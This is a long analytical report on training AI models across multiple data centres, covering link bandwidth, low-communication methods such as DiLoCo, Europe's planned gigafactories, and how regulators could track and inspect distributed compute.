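Engineers can also divide the model itself, so that different chips hold different layers or different parts of one layer. The chips must then exchange data much more often. Avraham and colleagues explain that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest connections, which are inside a single server. Most plans for linking distant sites therefore use data parallelism between sites and divide the model within each site.

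### Delay and capacity

A long cable can slow down step 4 through delay and limited capacity. Delay is the time a signal takes to arrive, and it depends on distance. Capacity is the number of bits the cable can carry per second, and a company can increase it by laying more fibre.

Delay is the smaller problem. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so a message and its reply take about 10 milliseconds over 1,000 km.

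For capacity, suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that the sites send 16 bits for each. Every exchange puts 16 trillion bits, or 16 terabits, on the link. If a batch takes five seconds to process and the developer will accept a 5% slowdown, the exchange has to finish in a quarter of a second:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{5\ \text{s} \times 0.05} = 64\ \text{terabits per second}$$

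Allowing 10 milliseconds for the delay raises this only to about 67.

Dedicated fibre can carry 64 terabits per second, though no ordinary internet connection comes close. On Epoch AI's assumptions about standard equipment, one pair of fibres carries 51.2 terabits per second, so two pairs would be enough. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that already joins two American data centres 83 km apart into one logical cluster over 12 strands of fibre. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the service's storage, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds. Even if that capacity is the total for both directions, the link carries 68 terabits per second each way, which is still more than 64.

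In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) calculated a round trip of 43 milliseconds between the American coasts and thought standard training would have great trouble with it. They expected delay, rather than capacity, to be the lasting limit, because the speed of light in glass is fixed. But 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a five-second training step. The delay becomes a serious problem only if steps are much shorter, which can happen when a developer adds chips without making the batches larger.

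### Exchanging updates less often

A developer without a 64-terabit link can let the sites work alone for longer between exchanges. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that most later work builds on. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps, typically tens or hundreds, and the copies diverge. Each site then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. A second optimiser (the rule that turns proposed changes into new weights) combines these totals, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues training from the result.

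If W is the number of weights, b the bits sent for each, t the time per step and a the slowdown the developer will accept, the required capacity is roughly

$$B = \frac{W \times b}{H \times t \times a}$$

Exchanging every 100 steps cuts the bandwidth needed in the example from 64 terabits per second to 640 gigabits. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, sends 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which lowers that to 160 gigabits. It also sends the model in pieces while the chips continue to compute, so the requirement can be even lower.

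Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated this for a model like DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights and 20-second steps. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second, DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 72, and DiLoCo with one every 300 steps needed 28. (Their starting figure is so far below 64 terabits partly because the steps are longer. Also, sending 671 billion 16-bit numbers at 687 gigabits per second takes about 16 seconds, so most of the transfer must overlap with computation.)

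The price is that the result is no longer the same as training at one site. In the original experiments, on models of up to 400 million weights, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 2.9% worse. Charles and colleagues then measured how the cost changes with the number of sites and the size of the model. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compared the final loss, another measure of prediction error, with that of ordinary data parallelism:

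| Weights in the model | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Training a model across more sites makes it worse, but the penalty is smaller for larger models. With two sites, the penalty disappears. With four, it had stopped shrinking by the time models reached 10 billion parameters, but this may not mean much, because the researchers predicted the settings for that run from smaller runs and didn't tune them.

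A 1% difference in loss matters because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. For a handful of large sites, that penalty is acceptable, and a developer can make up for it by training for longer.

By 2026 Google had also stopped making the sites wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready. It waits briefly for the others, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends the merged result back. A site that fails or falls behind misses a round and catches up later.

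The short wait is important. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, the slowest sites ran 18% behind the fastest. Merging updates as soon as any one site was ready kept all the chips busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the wait, the chips still stayed busy and the score was 37.0.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the system to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, with only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. Existing connections between data centres can provide that bandwidth. In the tests that compared model quality, the system's average benchmark score was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training.

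In a chart in the same post, chips do useful work 88% of the time under heavy hardware failure, compared with 27% for the conventional method. Both figures come from simulation, and the 27% is for a version that stops completely whenever a chip fails. The technical paper also reports 58% for a version that can drop failed chips and carry on. The advantage is still large, and it is greatest for runs with over a million chips.

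In the newest work, *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites joined by long-distance fibre to test how good the connection needs to be. On a small task, sending 5 bits per weight was enough, and each site could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm. Telecoms engineers, by contrast, normally design such links to work 99.999% of the time. The sites also share scaling numbers, one for each block of 32 values, and these have to arrive intact. In a test with a small language model, one wrong bit per million in the scaling numbers ruined the run. The models were tiny (the one for the small task had 22,000 weights), so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones.

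All this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, which have trillions of weights. Google's comparisons of model quality with conventional training went up to only 10 billion. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model trained by volunteers, used a method related to DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes. The trend with size is encouraging, but a company about to spend billions of dollars on a run would be relying on extrapolation. With a fast enough link, it could avoid that risk by using ordinary data parallelism, which is probably why the biggest companies are laying so much fibre.

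### A ten-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI has worked out what ordinary data parallelism would require at a scale well beyond any current site. It looked for spare electricity in the eastern United States and found 23 gas power plants, from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity. Together these come to just over 10 gigawatts (GW), about eight times the power of Colossus 2 in late November 2026. Epoch imagined a data centre at each plant, joined by a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

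Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. They could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak performance. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest useful batch for so much data is 1.1 billion tokens. The run would need about 1.8 million updates, each taking no more than 4.8 seconds, to finish in 100 days. If the exchange can add 5% to that time, the sites have about 250 milliseconds for each one. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. At 16 bits per weight, each link has to carry about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), which takes 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second. The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most 105 days.

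Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Most of the cost of a fibre route is digging the trench, so putting 120 pairs of fibres in it adds relatively little. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. By comparison, the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

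The batch size is the least well-supported number in the design. Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller experiments, and DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were still the limit, the 10 GW run would need about 32 million updates, each lasting 0.27 seconds. Each exchange would then have to finish within 14 milliseconds, which is less time than a signal takes to travel round the ring. Extra fibre would not solve this, so the developer would have to shorten the ring, exchange updates less often, or accept a much slower run. On the other hand, Epoch AI cautiously assumed that the chips do nothing during an exchange, when in practice some of the transfer can overlap with computation.

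The power supply is also hypothetical. Epoch AI doesn't expect those 23 plants to be available, and uses them only to show that this much capacity exists across separate sites.

### Why companies still prefer one campus

Epoch AI concludes that splitting a training run across sites is technically feasible, but expects companies to choose a single large campus when they can get one. Long links add points of failure, and saving progress, scheduling work and synchronising are harder across many sites than at one. Each site also needs its own permits, workers and materials, and the fibre needs permission from every state it crosses.

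A campus also gives its owner a wider choice of training methods. Any method that works across distant sites will work on a campus, but if somebody invents a better one that needs constant communication, the owner of a scattered network can't use it.

The difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site pushes companies toward using several. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the strongest American transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI predicted that companies would build single sites of up to about 1 GW, and would prefer linked sites once they wanted more than 10 GW.

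Microsoft linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites well before either reached several gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site uses 636 megawatts for computing. This suggests that the preference for a single campus is weaker than Epoch AI thought, at least for a company that already owns a large network.

### Companies that have linked their sites

Google has the longest record of training models across sites. It trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, and Epoch AI reports that it split Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Google's sites are close together. Around Council Bluffs, Iowa, three are about 15 miles apart and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Nebraska, so the delay between them is under a millisecond. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the group to reach a gigawatt by 2026.

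OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the other well-known model trained across multiple sites. Nvidia tested a much longer link by training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. This model is about half the size of DeepSeek v3 and nearly 30 times the size of Google's 12-billion-weight model.

Microsoft has made the largest public commitment. According to its *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year and also connected the new sites to older supercomputers, so it can mix generations of chips. Microsoft says it designed the system for models with hundreds of trillions of weights. The Wisconsin site began full operation in June 2026, as ServerNews reported in *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

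Neither of Microsoft's two accounts names a model trained across both sites, so they are evidence of the network's purpose, not of a completed frontier run. Still, Microsoft probably wouldn't build a dedicated network on this scale if it doubted that the sites could work together. Suppliers are acting on the same expectation. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all working on networking across regions.

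In each of these networks, a single company chose the chips and software and decides what runs. Distance alone doesn't stop scattered sites from training a large model, but Europe would have difficulty reproducing that central control.

### What Europe's sites could train

The formula C = N × P × U × T gives an upper limit on the training compute of each European site. If a run lasts 100 days and each H100 averages 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, one H100 contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

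The earlier estimate for Colossus 2 assumed 8-bit numbers and 30% of peak. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so this gives totals about one and a half times as large. The table shows both, and then what would happen if each chip were one of Nvidia's newer GB200s, at 8 bits and 30% of peak:

| Site or plan | Number of chips | FLOP, H100s at 16 bits | FLOP, H100s at 8 bits | FLOP, GB200s at 8 bits |
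|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's AI Factory | 2,100 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | already built |
| Large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | no change |
| One gigafactory in the 2025 plan | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| All seven gigafactories at opening | 220,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | no change |

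Newer chips increase a plan's total compute only if the plan specifies a number of physical chips. The 2026 tender sets its minimum in H100-equivalents, so a consortium that buys faster chips can meet it with fewer of them. About 16,000 GB200s would satisfy a requirement for 40,000 H100-equivalents.

Companies rarely publish the compute behind their models, so figures for frontier models are estimates. Epoch AI describes its 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP design as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which was then the largest known run. That puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A large gigafactory at its minimum opening size could match that by itself in eight months to a year.

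But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run of December 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt site can do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is in the same range. All seven gigafactories at their opening size, working together for 100 days, would reach 15% to 23% of the trend figure.

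If every site reached its second-phase minimum, together they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That would be close to the frontier of late 2026, but much of the EU money for it depends on a budget that starts in 2028.

Linking sites would therefore let Europe train a model at the level of the 2025 frontier within a few months. Matching the newest American models would take several times as many chips, wherever they were located.

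The link would be affordable. By the usual rules of thumb (six operations per weight per token, and 20 tokens per weight), 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP suits a model with about 2.5 trillion weights. With batches the size of DeepSeek v3's, a step would last about 11 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism would need roughly 75 terabits per second between neighbouring sites, or two pairs of fibres with modern equipment. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps, at 4 bits per weight, would need about 190 gigabits per second, a quarter of the capacity of a standard 800-gigabit channel. By Epoch AI's figure for eight sites, exchanging updates this rarely would waste about a third of the compute.

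### What stands between the chips and a model

These totals assume that one developer gets every chip at seven sites for 100 days without interruption, which is unlikely.

The consortia are separate businesses with their own customers, and nobody is responsible for coordinating a training run across them. The EU and the states will buy only part of the computing time. Public money can cover about a third of the equipment cost. If the EU and the states bought a third of the hours at all seven sites, they would have about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. Universities, start-ups and government bodies would compete for those hours, so giving them all to one model for three months would be both a political and a technical decision. A private developer could rent the remaining hours, but would have to negotiate with up to seven operators for the same dates.

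The AI Factories would be harder to combine because LUMI uses AMD chips, while sites such as JUPITER use Nvidia's. Douillard and colleagues designed DiLoCo so that each site could use its own type of chip, and Google has since successfully mixed two generations of its own chips, but both generations run the same software. A European team would have to maintain two versions of its training program, one for each company's chips, and make sure they produced compatible updates. Adding the small sites might not be worth the effort, since Luxembourg's 2,100 chips would add less than 1% to the seven gigafactories.

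Links would also take time to arrange. The tender requires fast fibre within a gigafactory, but not between gigafactories. American companies can often use unused fibre that was laid years ago. Patel and colleagues note that spare fibre can be much scarcer outside the United States, where a company may get only two to four pairs in some cities. That would still be enough for the European run described above if the operator could use all of it. Existing connections might be enough for low-communication methods, which is the main reason the research since 2023 matters to Europe.

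The supply of skilled staff may be the tightest limit. A multi-site run needs engineers who have trained very large models and can diagnose a fault that appears at one site and spreads to the others. CEPS counts the difficulty of attracting and keeping talent among Europe's main weaknesses in AI. Each of seven sites would also need a local team. A run at one consortium's single large site, or across the four linked sites that Nokia and its partners propose, would need fewer agreements and fewer experts than a run across the whole programme.

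A determined group of governments could overcome these obstacles by reserving computing time, signing one contract and hiring a team. But the obstacles make Europe's total number of chips a poor guide to what anyone there could train next year.

### Training over the public internet

Volunteer runs have the opposite problem from the gigafactories. Their organisers have coordinated many owners and types of hardware, but they have very little compute.

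Training DeepSeek v3 over home internet connections, which upload at about 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism. For a December 2025 study, Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on ways around this limit. Developers can exchange updates less often, encode them in fewer bits, send only the largest changes, or split the model so that each machine handles a few layers. Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably train a frontier-sized model over the internet by combining these methods, with some loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. If the trend from one to eight sites continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one to get the same result.

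The later Pluralis-8B run supports the technical half of that conclusion. Avraham and colleagues report that each unit of computing power produced 63% as much training as in a cluster of H100s at one site, and that the results came close to those of a centralised run. In smaller tests, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange, and recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

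But the scale was small. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which for a model of that size is about 9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. About 22 H100s running at 40% of their peak could do the same.

At the time of Epoch AI's study, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. They were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI doubts. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached a speed that would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4 and less than JUPITER could do. A comparison with Bitcoin gives a higher figure. Its participants own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would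 buy a gigawatt site, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Bitcoin's participants bought their equipment because the network pays them, whereas Folding@home's mostly donated spare time on machines they already had. The growth of training over the internet may therefore depend less on bandwidth than on whether organisers find a way to pay participants. Pluralis is trying to do this by keeping the finished weights divided among the participants, so that nobody can copy the model and the network can charge for its use. Epoch AI thinks internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

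## Finding the sites and checking what they run

Training over the internet will probably stay far behind the frontier for years, so an authority that wants to know about the most capable models has to watch data centres. Very large ones are easy to watch, but Transformer reports the worry that if developers learn to manage without multi-gigawatt sites, governments will find it much harder to track who owns which chips.

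Spreading the chips could cause two problems. An authority may fail to find the smaller sites, which better searching would fix. But even if it finds them all, it may have no rule that applies, because each site is below the size at which legal duties begin, even though together they are training one large model.

### How small a site can overseers find?

Analysts use satellite images of a site's buildings, cooling units and substation to estimate how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI acknowledges that this works less well below about 100 MW. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server, network and storage equipment, so 100 MW can power roughly 70,000 of them. Newer chips using the same power could provide as much computing as almost 120,000 H100s, based on the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI's figures imply for Colossus 2.

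A site can therefore be large by European standards and still be hard to spot from above. In 100 days, 70,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of what Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. A large gigafactory that opened with the minimum of 40,000 chips would also be under 100 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, classes satellite images among the less robust methods, useful mainly as a supplement to others.

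Electricity companies know about much smaller sites, because every large customer needs a connection and a meter, but they may not know what the customer does with the power. Connections of 100 MW are rare enough for an official to ask about each one. A 5 MW connection would run about 3,500 H100s, but it could just as well supply a factory, a hospital or an ordinary data centre. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because electricity has so many other uses. A site with its own gas turbines may also take little power from the grid, though the turbines need permits and fuel.

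Sales records can help a government find sites of any size. It could require the few firms that supply AI chips to report every buyer and the number of chips delivered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI far more capable than people, and this kind of tracking is central to it. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 350 cost about $11 million, and a purchase that large leaves invoices, customs forms and probably a loan agreement.

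But the trail gets weaker each time somebody resells the chips, and it leads to their owner, who may be renting them to someone else. It also starts only when a government begins keeping records, so it misses chips sold earlier. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall when the monitored stock grows. They therefore disagree with people who think the older chips hardly matter because new ones will soon greatly outnumber them. They propose that intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips using whistleblowers, power records and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious, undeclared sites).

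### What the EU's register records

Europe already has a register that covers quite small sites. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report every year on any data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have an installed power demand of at least 500 kW, excluding cooling. That is enough power for about 350 H100s, or nearly 600 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio. In 100 days, 350 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 1/400 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even Luxembourg's planned AI Factory, with 2,100 chips, would be well above the threshold.

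The register exists to measure energy use. For each site, it lists the names and contact details of the owner and operator, the municipality, opening date, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. Operators report server capacity on a scale designed for ordinary processors, but they don't have to report how many AI chips they have, who their customers are or what those customers run. At a colocation data centre, where customers bring their own servers, the operator may not know exactly what equipment is in the building.

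An official could still use these figures to list likely AI sites by dividing each site's installed power by the area of its computer rooms, because AI servers draw much more power per square metre than ordinary ones.

The register's figures on data traffic could help identify sites that work together. Operators report the capacity of their connections and the amount of data that enters and leaves each year. The training run described earlier, spread across seven gigafactories, would need links of roughly 75 terabits per second if the sites used ordinary data parallelism. In the register's units, that is more than 9,000 gigabytes per second, which an official would probably notice. Low-communication training would send much less data between sites, so it would be harder to detect this way.

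A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would end collection of the traffic figures because a planned energy label doesn't need them and parts of the industry had trouble reporting them. That is reasonable for an energy register, but the register would lose its only information that bears directly on multi-site training.

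The register is also slow. Operators report each May on the previous calendar year, so a site that opened in January 2026 need not appear until May 2027. A developer could plan and finish a 100-day training run in that time.

Early compliance was poor. In the first round, in 2024, 770 data centres reported, about 35% of the number thought to exist in the EU. The true compliance rate may be higher, since some of the others were probably below the 500 kW reporting threshold. There were no usable figures for six countries, including Slovenia, which hosts an AI Factory. Still, only 55 of the sites that reported were above 10 MW, enough to power about 7,000 H100s, so an official who wanted to check every site of that size could have started with those.

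The Commission can see every entry in the register, while each national government sees only those for its own territory, and both must keep information about individual sites confidential. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope secured the confidentiality clause. The clause prevents outside researchers from checking their satellite estimates against the register. It matters less to Commission officials, the only people who can compare sites across all 27 countries.

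A revised draft from July 2026 would change some of this. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the draft keeps the 500 kW threshold, lets smaller sites and those under construction report voluntarily, and exempts data centres that support defence. Each reporting site would get a public label, starting in August 2027. The Commission would have to review the scheme by the end of 2028, and could consider measures of computing performance and audits of what operators report. Adding the number and type of AI chips to the register would be a small change by comparison, and would make it far more useful for overseeing AI.

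### Rules that count one site at a time

The register requires a separate entry for every location, and for every data centre on a shared campus. An energy official needs that detail, but an AI regulator would have to add up all the sites that one developer uses. Cluster-size thresholds have the same problem if they apply to each building separately.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rahman (2026) found that cluster-size thresholds alone are not enough to stop developers from evading the rules by splitting training among small sites. Rahman recommends adding chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and thresholds that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

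Most of these measures apply to the developer as a whole rather than to a single site. Chip tracking can add up all the chips one buyer receives, wherever they go. Auditors can add up a developer's spending, because it still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff when its hardware is scattered. Employees may know about a project that the accounts describe as something else. The memory threshold, however, still applies to each cluster, and it covers hardware that is fairly slow but can hold a large model.

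These measures matter most for developers that want to avoid attention. For a company like Microsoft, which publicised the link between its Fairwater sites, a rule that counts linked sites as one cluster would probably be enough. A developer that wants to hide might buy through several subsidiaries or rent from several providers. Investigators would then have to work out who controls each company.

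### Sites that governments already know about

Officials learn the location and planned size of an EU-funded gigafactory before the consortium installs any chips. The consortium's bid must set out the investment timeline and the public support requested for each phase, according to EuroHPC JU.

The AI Factories also keep records about their users. Applicants for computing time through EuroHPC JU's calls fill in an online form, and reviewers assess the application. Successful applicants generally agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications and submit a report when they finish. The centre that runs the machine then decides which people can log in. The user rules of CINECA (2024), the Italian centre that hosts EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer, define a user as an individual with a personal username who gets access through a project with an authorised budget.

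That budget is useful for oversight because it limits the size of a training run in advance. One million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a project would need about seven million hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Overseers could ignore most projects and read the applications of the few that ask for millions of hours.

The records also have gaps. An application contains the applicant's own description of the work, and the final report arrives after the work is over. Neither proves what the chips computed. Each project has a separate budget, and governments hand out their own share of the hours, so a team could get time from both EuroHPC and a national programme without any office adding up the total. The common portal that EuroHPC has commissioned could make a team's total easier to find if it keeps a single record of all allocations.

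Less information will be available about the gigafactories, because the consortia will sell much of the computing time to commercial customers who never apply to EuroHPC. While several consortia are still competing for its money, EuroHPC could write contracts that require them to report those customers.

Public funding shortens the list of sites that an authority has to look for, but it doesn't help find the data centres that private companies are building in Europe without it. A developer with something to hide is unlikely to choose a publicly funded machine, because using one requires an application.

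### Checking how a site uses its chips

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did anyone use the chips at known sites for undeclared work?
- Are there any sites that nobody declared?

A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these questions is hardest for the authority to answer, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance at the weakest point. Perfect records at 19 public sites achieve little if a developer can easily hide a twentieth. Small violations can also add up across categories, and Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the thresholds to allow for this. With two categories, each threshold would be half the overall limit. Likewise, if a developer could use five sites, the limit on each site would have to be a fifth of the limit on the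 whole run.

At a commercial site, the operator first needs to know who is paying, who controls the company and how much computing it has bought. These checks can identify a large customer at one provider, but unless providers share what they know, they won't detect the problem Kryś and colleagues warn about, where a customer splits its computing among several providers.

Supercomputing centres normally keep workload records with a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and logs who ran each one, on how many chips and for how long. These logs show how much computing was done but not what it was for. Baker and colleagues propose that large operators declare much more, including the training code, the data and the finished weights. Developers guard these closely, so checks would have to run on secure machines that reveal only whether the work complied.

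Someone must then test whether the declarations are true. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Method | How it works | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip accepts only approved system software and logs what it does | Early versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips, and a trusted computer compares it with the declared work | Needs research, new devices and testing |
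| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and the declared work has to account for all of it | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowing | Staff can report violations safely | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries can't easily check the results |

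The methods that rely on people are therefore available now, while the technical ones need more work. In a small trial of one technical method, the UK's AI Security Institute ran safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined using confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data hidden even while the chip processes it. This let the developer and the tester keep their material secret from each other. But both took part willingly, and a government that expects cheating would need much stronger protection against tampering.

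MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes three methods that its staff presented at a workshop in July. The first is a program that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. The second is a device that taps every cable into and out of a data centre and keeps a coded fingerprint of the traffic, so that an auditor can later check the operator's account against it. The third is a way to repeat a finished model's computations exactly, even on different hardware. Auditors previously had to accept an approximate match, which left room for cheating. These are research results, and operators would still have to build and install the equipment.

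A security feature works the same in any building. Sensors are less useful at small sites, because modest amounts of undeclared work can fall within their margin of error. The taps on outside cables could work better when the chips are spread out, because sites working on the same run have to send their updates through the cables that auditors monitor.

More sites also mean more staff who might report a violation. If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 39%. With 250 people, it is 92%. But staff at a small site may know only that a customer has rented some chips, and so have nothing to report.

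### What inspections cost and what they catch

Inspecting a site costs a fixed amount for things such as travel, security clearance and monitoring equipment, plus an amount for each chip. For S sites with N chips in total, the yearly cost is

$$\text{cost} = S \times F + N \times v$$

where F is the fixed cost per site and v the cost per chip. No published figures exist for such a programme, so suppose that F is $2 million and v is $20. Monitoring 600,000 chips, the minimum for all seven gigafactories in their second phase, would cost $14 million a year at one site, $26 million at seven and $50 million at nineteen. At the H100 price given earlier, the chips would cost almost $19 billion, so even $50 million is less than 0.3% of that.

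If the same chips were split among sites of 350 chips each, there would be more than 1,700 sites, and monitoring them would cost about $3.4 billion a year, or 18% of the price of the chips. Oversight is therefore affordable when compute is spread over a dozen or two large sites, but not over thousands of small ones unless remote monitoring makes the fixed cost per site much lower.

An authority that can't afford to watch every site could choose some at random. Suppose it inspects 4 of the 19 AI Factories. If a forbidden run uses k of them, the chance that the inspectors visit at least one of those is

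$$P = 1 - \binom{19-k}{4} \bigg/ \binom{19}{4}$$

Splitting a run across several sites makes inspectors much more likely to visit one where part of it is happening. If they visit 4 of 19 sites at random, the chance is 21% for a run at one site and 74% for a run at five.

Inspectors who visit a site must still recognise the run. Suppose they do so 90% of the time when the whole run is at one site. The overall chance of catching a single-site run is then 19%. If the run is split across five sites, inspectors see only a fifth of the work at each. If they recognise that fifth 20% of the time, the overall chance is about 20%, so the developer gains nothing by splitting the run. If they recognise it only 5% of the time, the overall chance drops to 5%, so splitting makes the run much harder to catch.

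Inspectors' ability to recognize what a site is running depends largely on the records they can see. An inspector who finds 2,000 chips busy with an unfamiliar program has little evidence of what it is for. If the site also records its outside connections, the inspector can see that the program exchanges updates with four other sites and ask about them. A visit six months after a run could still reveal it if there is a year of logs, whereas without good records an inspector has to arrive during the run. Four rounds of inspections a year, each choosing 4 sites at random, would have a 61% chance of reaching any particular site.

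Random inspection fails if operators know the dates in advance and can pause the work, if inspectors in different countries don't share their findings, or if part of the run is at an unlisted site.

The 21% and 74% figures both assume that the compute is already spread over 19 sites. If the same chips were at four sites, the same four teams could inspect every site each time and would be certain to visit any run. The figures show that splitting a run is risky for a developer who wants to hide it, but they don't show that governments make inspection easier by building more sites.

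### Monitoring clusters of more than 16 chips

If small clusters can escape attention, a government could simply lower the threshold until almost nothing does. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, propose to do this worldwide. Under their treaty, led by the United States and China, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The table compares this limit with the others, again assuming H100s at 40% of their peak:

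| Threshold | Power | H100s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that Epoch AI finds harder to spot | under 100 MW | 70,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest size class in the EU register | over 10 MW | 7,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Duty to report to the EU register | 500 kW | 350 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Monitoring under the draft treaty | about 22 kW | 16 | 5.6 × 10²² |

The limit supports the treaty's rules on training, which would ban any new run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than the estimated compute used to train existing models such as DeepSeek-R1. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Smaller runs would need no permission.

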